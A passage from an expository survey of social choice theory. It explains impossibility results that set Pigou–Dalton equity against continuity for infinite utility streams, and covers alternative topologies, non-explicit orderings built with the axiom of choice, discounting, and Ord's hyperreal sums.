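The first n utilities of x add up to 2(1 − 1/2^n), which is less than 2, so each of the first n generations in xn has less than 2/n. Each has about 0.2 at n = 10 and about 0.02 at n = 100. Later generations have even less, so xn converges to (0, 0, 0, ...) in the sup distance. By upper semi-continuity, x is strictly better than xn once n is large enough. But xn Lorenz dominates x, so x cannot be strictly better under the weak Lorenz principle.

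The proof uses the weak Lorenz principle only for complete equalisation. Hara and colleagues point out in their 2006 draft that a much weaker principle is therefore enough. It only forbids ranking a stream above the one obtained by giving each of the first n generations their average utility.

The version with transfers needs an extra condition. To turn x2 into x3, generations 1 and 2 each give 1/6 to generation 3. Getting from xn to the next stream takes n transfers, so getting from x to x100 takes 1 + 2 + ... + 99 = 4,950 transfers. The weak Pigou–Dalton principle implies that none of these transfers makes things worse, but it does not compare the first stream with the last. Hara and colleagues therefore assume negative transitivity, meaning that if x is not strictly better than y, and y is not strictly better than z, then x is not strictly better than z. For a complete relation, this is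 equivalent to transitivity.

Transitive strict preference would not be enough. Suppose a planner ranks one stream strictly above another exactly when generations 1 and 2 are both better off in it, and treats all other pairs as ties. This relation is complete, continuous and quasi-transitive. It satisfies weak Pareto and the weak Pigou–Dalton principle, the latter because a single transfer cannot make both generations worse off. But it violates the weak Lorenz principle, because it ranks (1, 1, 0, 0, ...) above (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, ...).

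The 2006 draft also considers another weakening, the altruistic equity principle. Under this principle, a transfer counts as an improvement only when the recipient gains more than the donor loses and the donor keeps at least as much as the recipient ends up with. Given transitivity and strong Pareto, the Pigou–Dalton principle implies the altruistic one. Hara and colleagues show that the altruistic principle also conflicts with weak Pareto and upper semi-continuity for acyclic relations, so the impossibility does not depend on approving transfers with no net gain.

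In Theorems 1 and 2, one transfer gives a strict preference, and further transfers contradict it. Here the strict preference has to come from a Pareto principle. The very weak Pareto principle never gives a strict preference that transfers contradict, because transfers cannot bring a stream close to one that is lower everywhere by a fixed margin. This follows from the infimum rule, since transfers never lower the infimum, but a fixed loss for everyone does.

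### Coarser and finer topologies

The sup distance is only one way to define closeness. A topology does so more generally by specifying the neighbourhoods of each stream, the sets that contain every stream close enough to it. One topology is coarser than another if it has fewer neighbourhoods, which makes it easier for sequences to converge.

One coarser alternative to the sup distance multiplies the difference in generation t by 1/2^t and adds up the results. A stream that gives 0 to the first ten generations and 1 to everyone afterwards has a sup distance of 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...), but a weighted distance of only 1/1024. If a planner ranks some stream above (0, 0, 0, ...), continuity in the weighted distance requires the planner to also rank it above every stream close enough to (0, 0, 0, ...) in that distance, including many that are far away in the sup distance.

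Continuity in a coarser topology is therefore a stronger demand. Any relation that satisfies it is also continuous in the sup distance, so the impossibility theorems apply. Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, argued that no topology on infinite streams is the natural one. He found that the product topology, which is closely related to the weighted distance, is myopic and conflicts with equity. He also found that the sup topology is the better choice if equity matters.

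Hara and colleagues generalise their theorems to all locally solid linear topologies. In a linear topology, adding streams and multiplying them by numbers are continuous operations. A set of streams is solid if, whenever it contains a stream, it also contains every stream whose utilities are no larger in absolute value. A linear topology is locally solid if every neighbourhood of (0, 0, 0, ...) contains a solid one.

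Every such topology is either the sup topology or coarser. To see why, take a solid neighbourhood of (0, 0, 0, ...). Since scalar multiplication is continuous, the neighbourhood contains the constant stream (δ, δ, δ, ...) for some small positive δ. Since it is solid, it also contains every stream within δ of zero in the sup distance. Theorems 1 and 2 therefore hold for all these topologies.

### Equal additions to everyone

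Finer topologies make continuity weaker, so they require a separate argument. Hara and colleagues use a condition called linear upper semi-continuity, which says that if x is strictly better than y, x must remain strictly better when everyone in y receives the same sufficiently small addition. This condition does not involve the distance between streams.

For a quasi-transitive relation that satisfies the very weak Pareto principle, the condition implies upper semi-continuity in the sup distance. Suppose x is strictly better than y, and remains so when 0.02 is added to every generation's utility in y. Any stream z within 0.01 of y is at least 0.01 below the raised version of y in every generation. The raised version is therefore strictly better than z by very weak Pareto, and x is strictly better than z by quasi-transitivity.

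It follows that no quasi-transitive relation satisfies very weak Pareto, linear upper semi-continuity and the Pigou–Dalton principle. Equal additions are continuous in every linear topology, so the impossibility holds for these relations in all linear topologies, including some finer than the sup topology.

Economists often assume that a social welfare function is concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. A concave function on a line segment is continuous except possibly at the ends, so a concave social welfare function satisfies linear upper semi-continuity, at least for streams that stay above the minimum utility by a fixed margin. On those streams, no concave social welfare function satisfies both very weak Pareto and Pigou–Dalton, even if we don't assume continuity explicitly. With finitely many generations, the sum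 of square roots satisfies both.

### Adding up the differences

These results do not cover every reasonable distance. The proof of Theorem 1 compares x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with streams x(n) in which 2^n generations each differ from x by 1/2^n. Whether these streams approach x depends on how the distance combines the differences. The table lists four distances, from the coarsest to the finest.

| Distance from x | x(1) | x(7) | As n grows |
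|---|---|---|---|
| Differences weighted by 1/2^t, then added | 0.375 | 0.008 | Tends to 0 |
| Largest difference (sup) | 0.5 | 0.008 | Tends to 0 |
| Square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.707 | 0.088 | Tends to 0 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 1 | 1 | Stays at 1 |

The impossibility holds for the first three distances, because the proof only needs x(n) to approach x. It fails for the fourth, the sum of absolute differences. Under that distance, 128 changes of 1/128 add up to as much as two changes of 1/2, so the sequence never gets closer to x.

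A relation that rewards every transfer can be continuous in this distance. Take streams of non-negative utilities and let g(u) = −exp(−u), a function that rises with utility but by less and less. Compare two streams only if the sum of their absolute differences is finite, and count x as at least as good as y when

Σ (g(xt) − g(yt)) ≥ 0

The relation is transitive, because these sums add up along a chain of comparisons. It satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, because a unit of utility raises g more for a poorer generation than for a richer one. It also satisfies the Lorenz principle and anonymity. It is incomplete, because it does not rank (2, 2, 2, ...) against (1, 1, 1, ...).

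In the sequence from the proof, the gain over x is 0.155 at x(1), 0.233 at x(2) and 0.274 at x(3), and it tends to (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 0.316. Each stream is better than the one before, so no loop arises. Continuity holds because, when utility is non-negative, g never changes faster than utility. Changes to x that add up to less than 0.15 change the sum by less than 0.15, so x(1) remains strictly better than the altered stream.

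A small extension makes the relation satisfy strong Pareto as well. The extended relation compares x with y whenever the losses in moving from y to x have a finite sum, even if the gains do not, and it counts an infinite total gain as positive, so (2, 2, 2, ...) is strictly better than (1, 1, 1, ...). Since it satisfies very weak Pareto, it must violate linear upper semi-continuity. It ranks x(1) above x, but if everyone in x receives an extra 0.000001, the total gain is infinite and the ranking reverses. The sum distance permits this reversal because it counts any equal addition for everyone as an infinitely large change. For the same reason, the sum distance does not produce a linear topology on the set of all bounded streams.

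The ranking can also be made complete, though not by an explicit rule. A free ultrafilter, a set-theoretic object whose existence follows from the axiom of choice, assigns a limit, possibly infinite, to every sequence of numbers, even one that oscillates forever. A planner can apply it to the running totals of g(xt) − g(yt) and rank x above y when the limit is positive. The resulting ordering satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Pigou–Dalton and is continuous in the sum distance. But as Lauwers stresses, nobody can write down a free ultrafilter, so a planner cannot use this ordering to make an actual choice.

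### Svensson's topology and the attempt to fit topology to order

Svensson had already used the sum of absolute differences, capped at 1, to avoid Diamond's theorem. Diamond's proof also relies on many small changes that always add up to 1, namely 2^k changes of 1/2^k each. Svensson found an ordering that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto and is continuous in the finer topology defined by this sum. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024) reviews his result and later work on it.

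Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra found a simple test for distances in a family that includes those in the table. If spreading a total utility of 1 over more and more generations brings the streams arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 0, ...), no relation that is continuous in that distance satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. With 100 generations at 0.01 each, the sup distance from zero is 0.01 and the root of the summed squares is 0.1, and both keep falling as generations are added. But the sum of absolute differences stays at 1, and within the family this distance gives the coarsest topology that allows anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together.

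Svensson's ordering does not rank every equalising change as an improvement. *An axiomatic approach to intergenerational equity* (Sakai, 2003) proved that some ordering satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto and also ranks every mixture of a stream and a finite rearrangement of it above both. Every Pigou–Dalton transfer produces such a mixture. For example, (0.7, 0.3, ...) is three-quarters of (0.9, 0.1, ...) plus one quarter of (0.1, 0.9, ...). Sakai also showed that no relation can satisfy both anonymity and continuity in the sup distance if, for each such pair of streams, it ranks at least one mixture above both.

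Estevan and colleagues ask which topologies make a given ranking continuous. They define continuity as Sakai did in 2006, by requiring judgements of "at least as good" to hold in the limit. Under this definition, every transitive ranking has a coarsest topology that makes it continuous, and the ranking is continuous in another topology exactly when that topology is finer.

This criterion can detect failures that Banerjee and Mitra's test misses. In one of Estevan and colleagues' examples, streams rank higher the fewer generations they have below 1/2. This ranking places (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, ...) above (0.5, 0, 1, 1, ...), because only the second stream has a generation below 1/2. But it places (0.499, 0.499, 1, 1, ...) below both, because that stream has two. The same holds if 0.499 is replaced by any number closer to 0.5 but still below it. The ranking is therefore discontinuous even in the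 sum distance, which passes Banerjee and Mitra's test.

One of their other theorems wrongly states that no transitive relation on non-negative streams can be continuous in the sum distance if it satisfies anonymity, a Pareto principle and Sakai's weaker condition on mixtures. The extended relation built from g is a counterexample. A stream and its finite rearrangement have the same total of g, and any mixture of the two that differs from both has a higher total.

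Estevan and colleagues also propose defining the distance from the ranking itself. In the simplest version, the distance from x to y is 0 if y is at least as good as x, and 1 otherwise. This distance is not symmetric, and it always makes at least half of continuity hold, but it no longer measures how similar two streams are. For example, if the ranking satisfies weak Pareto, the distance from (0, 0, 0, ...) to (1, 1, 1, ...) is 0, while the distance back is 1. Lauwers makes a related objection using the discrete topology, which treats any two different streams as far apart. Every ranking is continuous in this topology, so requiring continuity does not rule out any rankings.

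## Which requirement to give up

Theorem 2 holds even if the planner accepts cycles and rejects anonymity, completeness and every Pareto principle. The planner therefore has to give up either continuity in the sup distance or the principle that every equalising change is a strict improvement.

### Giving up continuity

Without continuity, the other principles are compatible. In *Ordering infinite utility streams*, Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2007) proved that some ordering satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, anonymity and strong Pareto. Since this ordering is transitive and anonymous, it also satisfies the Lorenz principle.

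Like Svensson, they begin with a partial ranking and then extend it. Their partial ranking places x above y if finitely many steps lead from y to x. Each step is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, a reordering of finitely many generations, or a gain for some generations with no loss to others, and at least one step must be a transfer or a gain. For example, their partial ranking places (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 3, 2, 2, ...), while Svensson's does not rank these two streams.

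These steps cannot form a loop, for much the same reason that transfers alone cannot. Generations not involved in any transfer or reordering can only gain. For the finitely many others, every transfer or gain raises the sum of −exp(−u), where u is a generation's utility, and reorderings leave the sum unchanged.

An ordering satisfies all three principles exactly when it extends this partial ranking, known as the generalised Lorenz criterion. Bossert and colleagues also show that a planner can favour the poor much more strongly. The planner can require that a stream never becomes worse when a richer generation loses any amount and a poorer one gains any amount, as long as the richer one stays richer. Together with anonymity and strong Pareto, this requirement leads to versions of leximin, which compares the worst-off generations first, then the second worst-off, and so on. Leximin ranks (0.2,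 0.11, 0.5, 0.5, ...) above (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, ...), although one generation loses 0.7 and the other gains only 0.01.

The difficulty is completing the ranking. The generalised Lorenz criterion does not rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because infinitely many generations lose whichever stream replaces the other. To fill such gaps, Bossert and colleagues use Szpilrajn's extension theorem, and with it the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. The proof shows that an ordering exists but does not specify how it ranks these two streams.

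Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that any proof that such an ordering exists must use some form of the axiom of choice. Luc Lauwers and William Zame each confirmed this in different ways. In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2009), Lauwers proved that any ordering that satisfies anonymity and Pareto yields a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has one infinite subset in the collection and another outside it. Proving that such a collection exists requires some form of the axiom of choice.

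Streams of zeros and ones are enough to show the connection. The following argument adapts a construction from Dubey and Laguzzi's *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026). Take an infinite set S of generations s1, s2, s3, ... in chronological order. Interval 1 runs from s1 to just before s2, interval 2 from s2 to just before s3, and so on. Let u(S) give 1 to the generations in odd-numbered intervals and 0 to everyone else, and let v(S) do the same for even-numbered intervals. Put S in the collection if v(S) is strictly better than u(S).

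- If S is in the collection, remove s1 to get T. Then u(T) is the same stream as v(S), while v(T) is u(S) without the ones in interval 1. So u(T) is better than u(S), which is better than v(T), and T is outside the collection.
- If S is outside the collection, keep only s2, s3, s6, s7, s10, s11, ... to get T. Then v(T) has ones wherever u(S) does, except in interval 1, and it also has ones in intervals 4, 8, 12, and so on. By anonymity we can move finitely many of these extra ones into interval 1, so v(T) is strictly better than u(S). In turn, u(S) is at least as good as v(S), which is better than u(T) because u(T) has ones only in intervals 2, 6, 10, and so on. So T is in the collection.

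A rule that ranked every pair of streams would therefore also define a non-Ramsey set.

Zame proved that, for utilities between 0 and 1, the set of pairs in which the first stream is at least as good as the second is not measurable, so a randomly drawn pair has no well-defined probability of belonging to it. It follows that the existence of such an ordering cannot be proved from the usual axioms of classical analysis, which allow an endless series of choices, each depending on the one before, but not the full axiom of choice. Zame also showed that such an ordering cannot be described explicitly.

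### An explicit ordering that favours early generations

Anonymity is the only equity principle used in either result, so an explicit ordering might still exist if we give up anonymity and keep Pigou–Dalton. Dubey and Laguzzi give such an ordering when the possible utility levels are well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty set of them has a lowest member, as with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

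Their ordering compares two streams one threshold at a time, starting at 0. If some generations are at 0 in only one of the streams, the earliest of them decides the ranking, and the stream in which it is above 0 is better. If the same generations are at 0 in both streams, the comparison moves to threshold 1, then to 2, and so on. For example, (3, 2, 2, 2, ...) ranks above (5, 0, 2, 2, ...) at threshold 0, because only the second stream leaves generation 2 at 0. The ordering satisfies both strong Pareto and Pigou–Dalton.

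This does not contradict the 2008 theorems, because with whole-number utilities every relation is continuous in the sup distance.

The ordering does violate anonymity. It ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, ...) because generation 1 is at 0 only in the second stream. The same rule ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 9, 9, 9, ...), although the first generation gains only 1 and every later generation loses 9. This makes the ordering an odd one for an egalitarian to adopt, even though it approves every transfer. Making it impartial would take more than a small change, because the argument with zeros and ones already rules out an explicit ordering that satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto.

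The rule also does not carry over to utilities between 0 and 1, because there may be no lowest threshold at which two streams differ. For example, swapping the members of each consecutive pair in (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) gives (1/2, 1, 1/8, 1/4, ...), and these two streams differ at arbitrarily low thresholds.

Dubey and Laguzzi prove that other orderings also cannot be given explicitly if they satisfy Strong Equity and the utility levels contain a subset ordered like the integers, as the range from 0 to 1 does. Any such ordering yields a non-Ramsey set. Strong Equity counts a change as a strict improvement when a richer generation loses any amount and a poorer one gains any amount, provided the richer one stays strictly richer. Their proofs for Pigou–Dalton also need utility levels that descend in equal steps without end, which a bounded range cannot contain. Their theorems therefore do not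 rule out an explicit ordering of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 that satisfies Pigou–Dalton but not anonymity.

### Asking for a real-valued function instead

A planner who gives up continuity might still want a social welfare function, as Basu and Mitra did. *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion* (Alcantud 2013) shows that no such function can satisfy two very weak conditions together when utility can take any value between 0 and 1. The first, monotonicity, says that one stream is at least as good as another if it gives no generation less. The second, the altruistic equity principle, approves only transfers with a net gain. Given monotonicity, Pigou–Dalton implies the altruistic equity principle, so no monotonic social welfare function satisfies Pigou–Dalton either.

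Four utility levels are enough for the proof, for example 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Assign the fractions between 0 and 1 to generations 3, 4, 5 and so on. For each number p between 0 and 1, define two streams that give 0.4 to every later generation whose fraction is below p and 0 to the rest. They differ only in the first two generations:

- The left stream gives 0.9 to generation 1 and 0.4 to generation 2.
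- The right stream gives 0.7 to each.

Generation 1 has 0.2 less in the right stream than in the left, and generation 2 has 0.3 more, so the right stream must have a higher value. The values of the two streams are the endpoints of an interval on the number line.

Take a larger number q and a generation k whose fraction lies between p and q. Start from the right stream for p. Raise generation 1 to 0.9, and raise every other generation whose fraction lies between p and q, except k, to 0.4. By monotonicity, the value does not fall. Then lower generation 2 from 0.7 to 0.4 and raise generation k from 0 to 0.4. The richer generation loses 0.3 and the poorer one gains 0.4, so the value rises. The result is the left stream for q. The interval for q therefore lies wholly above the interval for p, which gives uncountably many separate intervals, as in Basu and Mitra's proof.

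Monotonicity is essential here. Alcantud showed in 2010 that some social welfare function satisfies Pigou–Dalton, anonymity and weak dominance, under which a gain for a single generation makes a stream better. One way to build such a function is to group together all streams that agree from some generation onwards and choose a representative of each group. A stream's score is the sum over generations of the difference between its value of −exp(−u) and its representative's, where u is a generation's utility. The sum is finite because only finitely many terms are nonzero.

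Within a group this works as an egalitarian would want, but comparisons between groups depend on the choice of representatives. If these include (0, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...), both score 0, while (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) scores about −0.63, so the function ranks a stream in which all generations but one have 1 below a stream in which everyone has 0. Picking the representatives also requires the axiom of choice, and no explicit method can replace it. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a function satisfying Pigou–Dalton and anonymity yields a non-Ramsey set even if the only possible utilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

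Strong Equity is even harder to represent. Dubey and Laguzzi show that, without monotonicity, a social welfare function satisfying it exists exactly when the set of utility levels is countable. They give an explicit function for seven levels, but any such function for eight levels yields a non-Ramsey set. If monotonicity is also required, Alcantud's theorem rules out such a function even for whole-number utilities.

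### Giving up strict equity

A planner who keeps continuity has to reject some transfers, or at least be indifferent to them. Requiring a net gain does not remove the conflict. Alcantud extends Theorem 1 to the altruistic equity principle, showing that no acyclic relation satisfies it together with either half of continuity in the sup distance.

His proof starts from (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Generation 2 gives up 1/3 and generation 1 gains 2/3, which leads to (2/3, 2/3, 0, 1, ...). A second round, of two transfers, leads to (4/9, 8/9, 4/9, 8/9, 0, 1, ...). In every transfer the poorer generation gains twice what the richer one loses, but the largest difference from the original stream shrinks by a third in each round. After 12 rounds it is below 0.008, and upper semi-continuity produces a cycle as before.

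Discounting is the most familiar way to keep continuity. Let W be the sum of −exp(−u) over all generations, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The weights add up to 2, so if no utility changes by more than 0.01, W changes by at most 0.02. W also satisfies strong Pareto, and it gives more weight to an extra unit of a generation's utility when that generation is poor.

But suppose generation 1 has 1, generation 5 has 0, and 0.1 moves from the first to the fifth. The loss to generation 1 lowers W by 0.0387. The gain to generation 5 would add 0.0952 at full weight, but with a weight of 1/16 it adds only 0.0059. W falls by about 0.033, so the planner rejects the transfer. The planner would accept the same transfer if the recipient were generation 2, but not if it were any later generation.

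A lower discount rate extends this limit but does not remove it. At 1.4 percent per period, the planner approves the transfer only if the recipient lives at most 64 periods later. In the sequence that proves Theorem 1, the version of W with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... avoids the loop because some of the transfers lower its value, including the transfer of 1/4 from generation 2, which has 1/2, to generation 4, which has nothing.

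The infimum rule satisfies both continuity and anonymity, so it never favours a generation because of its date. But it is indifferent to many transfers that count as improvements under discounting, which is sensitive to inequality among generations that live close together in time. The choice between the two rules depends on whether the planner cares more about impartiality or about inequality among generations above the worst-off.

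### Whether small changes should matter

The best argument for continuity is that nobody can measure or predict a generation's utility exactly, so a strict judgement that the slightest error could reverse is of little use. In the numerical proof of Theorem 1, any ordering that satisfies Pigou–Dalton ranks x(1) above x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) but ranks x(40) above x(1), although no generation's utility differs by more than a trillionth between x and x(40). Even a planner who knew every utility to within a trillionth might be unable to tell whether a stream ranks above or below x(1).

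The reply is that x(40) differs from x for more than a trillion generations. The sup distance measures only the largest individual change, not how many people are affected. In Alcantud's sequence, the stream after 12 rounds is within 0.008 of the original, but 2,048 poor generations have each gained that much, and total utility has risen by about 15.8, whereas the first transfer raises it by only 1/3. A planner who values these gains has a reason, unrelated to measurement error, to prefer the later stream, but continuity in the sup distance requires the planner to disregard that reason.

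Bossert and colleagues agree with this reply. In response to the earlier impossibility theorems, they consider continuity and real-valued representation the most natural assumptions to drop, because both may be too demanding for infinite streams. They regard strong Pareto and anonymity as "on much more solid ground".

Measuring closeness by the sum of absolute differences takes account of how many generations differ, but it does not fully answer the argument from error, because continuity in that distance does not protect against an instrument that reads slightly low for every generation.

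Ord (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* that infinite values tend to arise even if the real future is finite. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant but we do not know how close it is to zero, the expected length of the future can be infinite even though the future is certain to end.

A long finite future raises nearly the same difficulty. Suppose x stops after a thousand generations, and a planner ranks streams by the sum of −exp(−u). The sum for x(1) exceeds the sum for x by about 0.155. If the planner has underestimated every utility in x by 0.0003, correcting the error adds about 0.205 to the sum for x and reverses the ranking. With a million generations, an error of 0.0000003 is enough to reverse it. The sum is continuous in both cases, but the more generations there are, the more precisely the planner must measure utilities. Formal continuity is therefore of little practical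 use in a very long finite future, so less is lost by giving it up in an infinite one.

### Infinite populations

Philosophers face the same choice when they compare infinite worlds. Pivato and Fleurbaey's survey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, describes the impossibility results as mainly a tension between Pareto and either anonymity or inequality aversion. The 2008 theorems are of a less common type, in which inequality aversion conflicts with continuity even without Pareto. The survey also covers core rankings, with which any acceptable ranking must agree, and criteria based on averages, the worst-off and hyperreal numbers. The generalised Lorenz criterion is one such core ranking for orderings that satisfy Pigou–Dalton, anonymity and strong Pareto.

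Hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Ord uses them to add up a stream without discounting. The running totals of (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3, ..., and he treats this sequence as a single infinite number, ω. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) is worth 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, ...) is worth ω − 1. The method satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity.

Ranking streams by the plain sum of utilities gives up continuity in the sup distance, as Diamond's theorem requires, because giving everyone the same extra utility, however little, has infinite value. This ranking is also indifferent to Pigou–Dalton transfers, which leave totals unchanged. Summing −exp(−u) instead of u would make every such transfer an improvement.

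Completeness is a problem here too. Whether (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is worth more than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) or exactly the same depends on which free ultrafilter is used to define the hyperreals. Ranking streams only when every ultrafilter gives the same result leaves some pairs unranked, while choosing one ultrafilter requires the axiom of choice. Ord cites Zame and Lauwers for the conclusion that no method satisfying strong Pareto and anonymity avoids both problems. He is also willing to give up the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns probabilities rather than the distance between streams, because his method ranks any positive real probability of ω, however small, above a guaranteed finite gain.

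Methods that rely on the order of utilities are harder to apply across space than across time. Ord's method can be applied to utility spread through an infinite universe, but it needs a point from which to start adding, and he notes that physical space is widely held to have no privileged origin. The 2008 theorems do not depend on a starting point. Transfers, the sup distance and cycles of preferences all stay the same when the generations are renumbered, so the conflict also arises for a countably infinite population with no natural order. Bossert and colleagues mention this interpretation for their own framework. Discounting is much less appealing in that setting. A weighted sum over people scattered through space would still be continuous, but someone would have to decide whose utility gets the largest weight.
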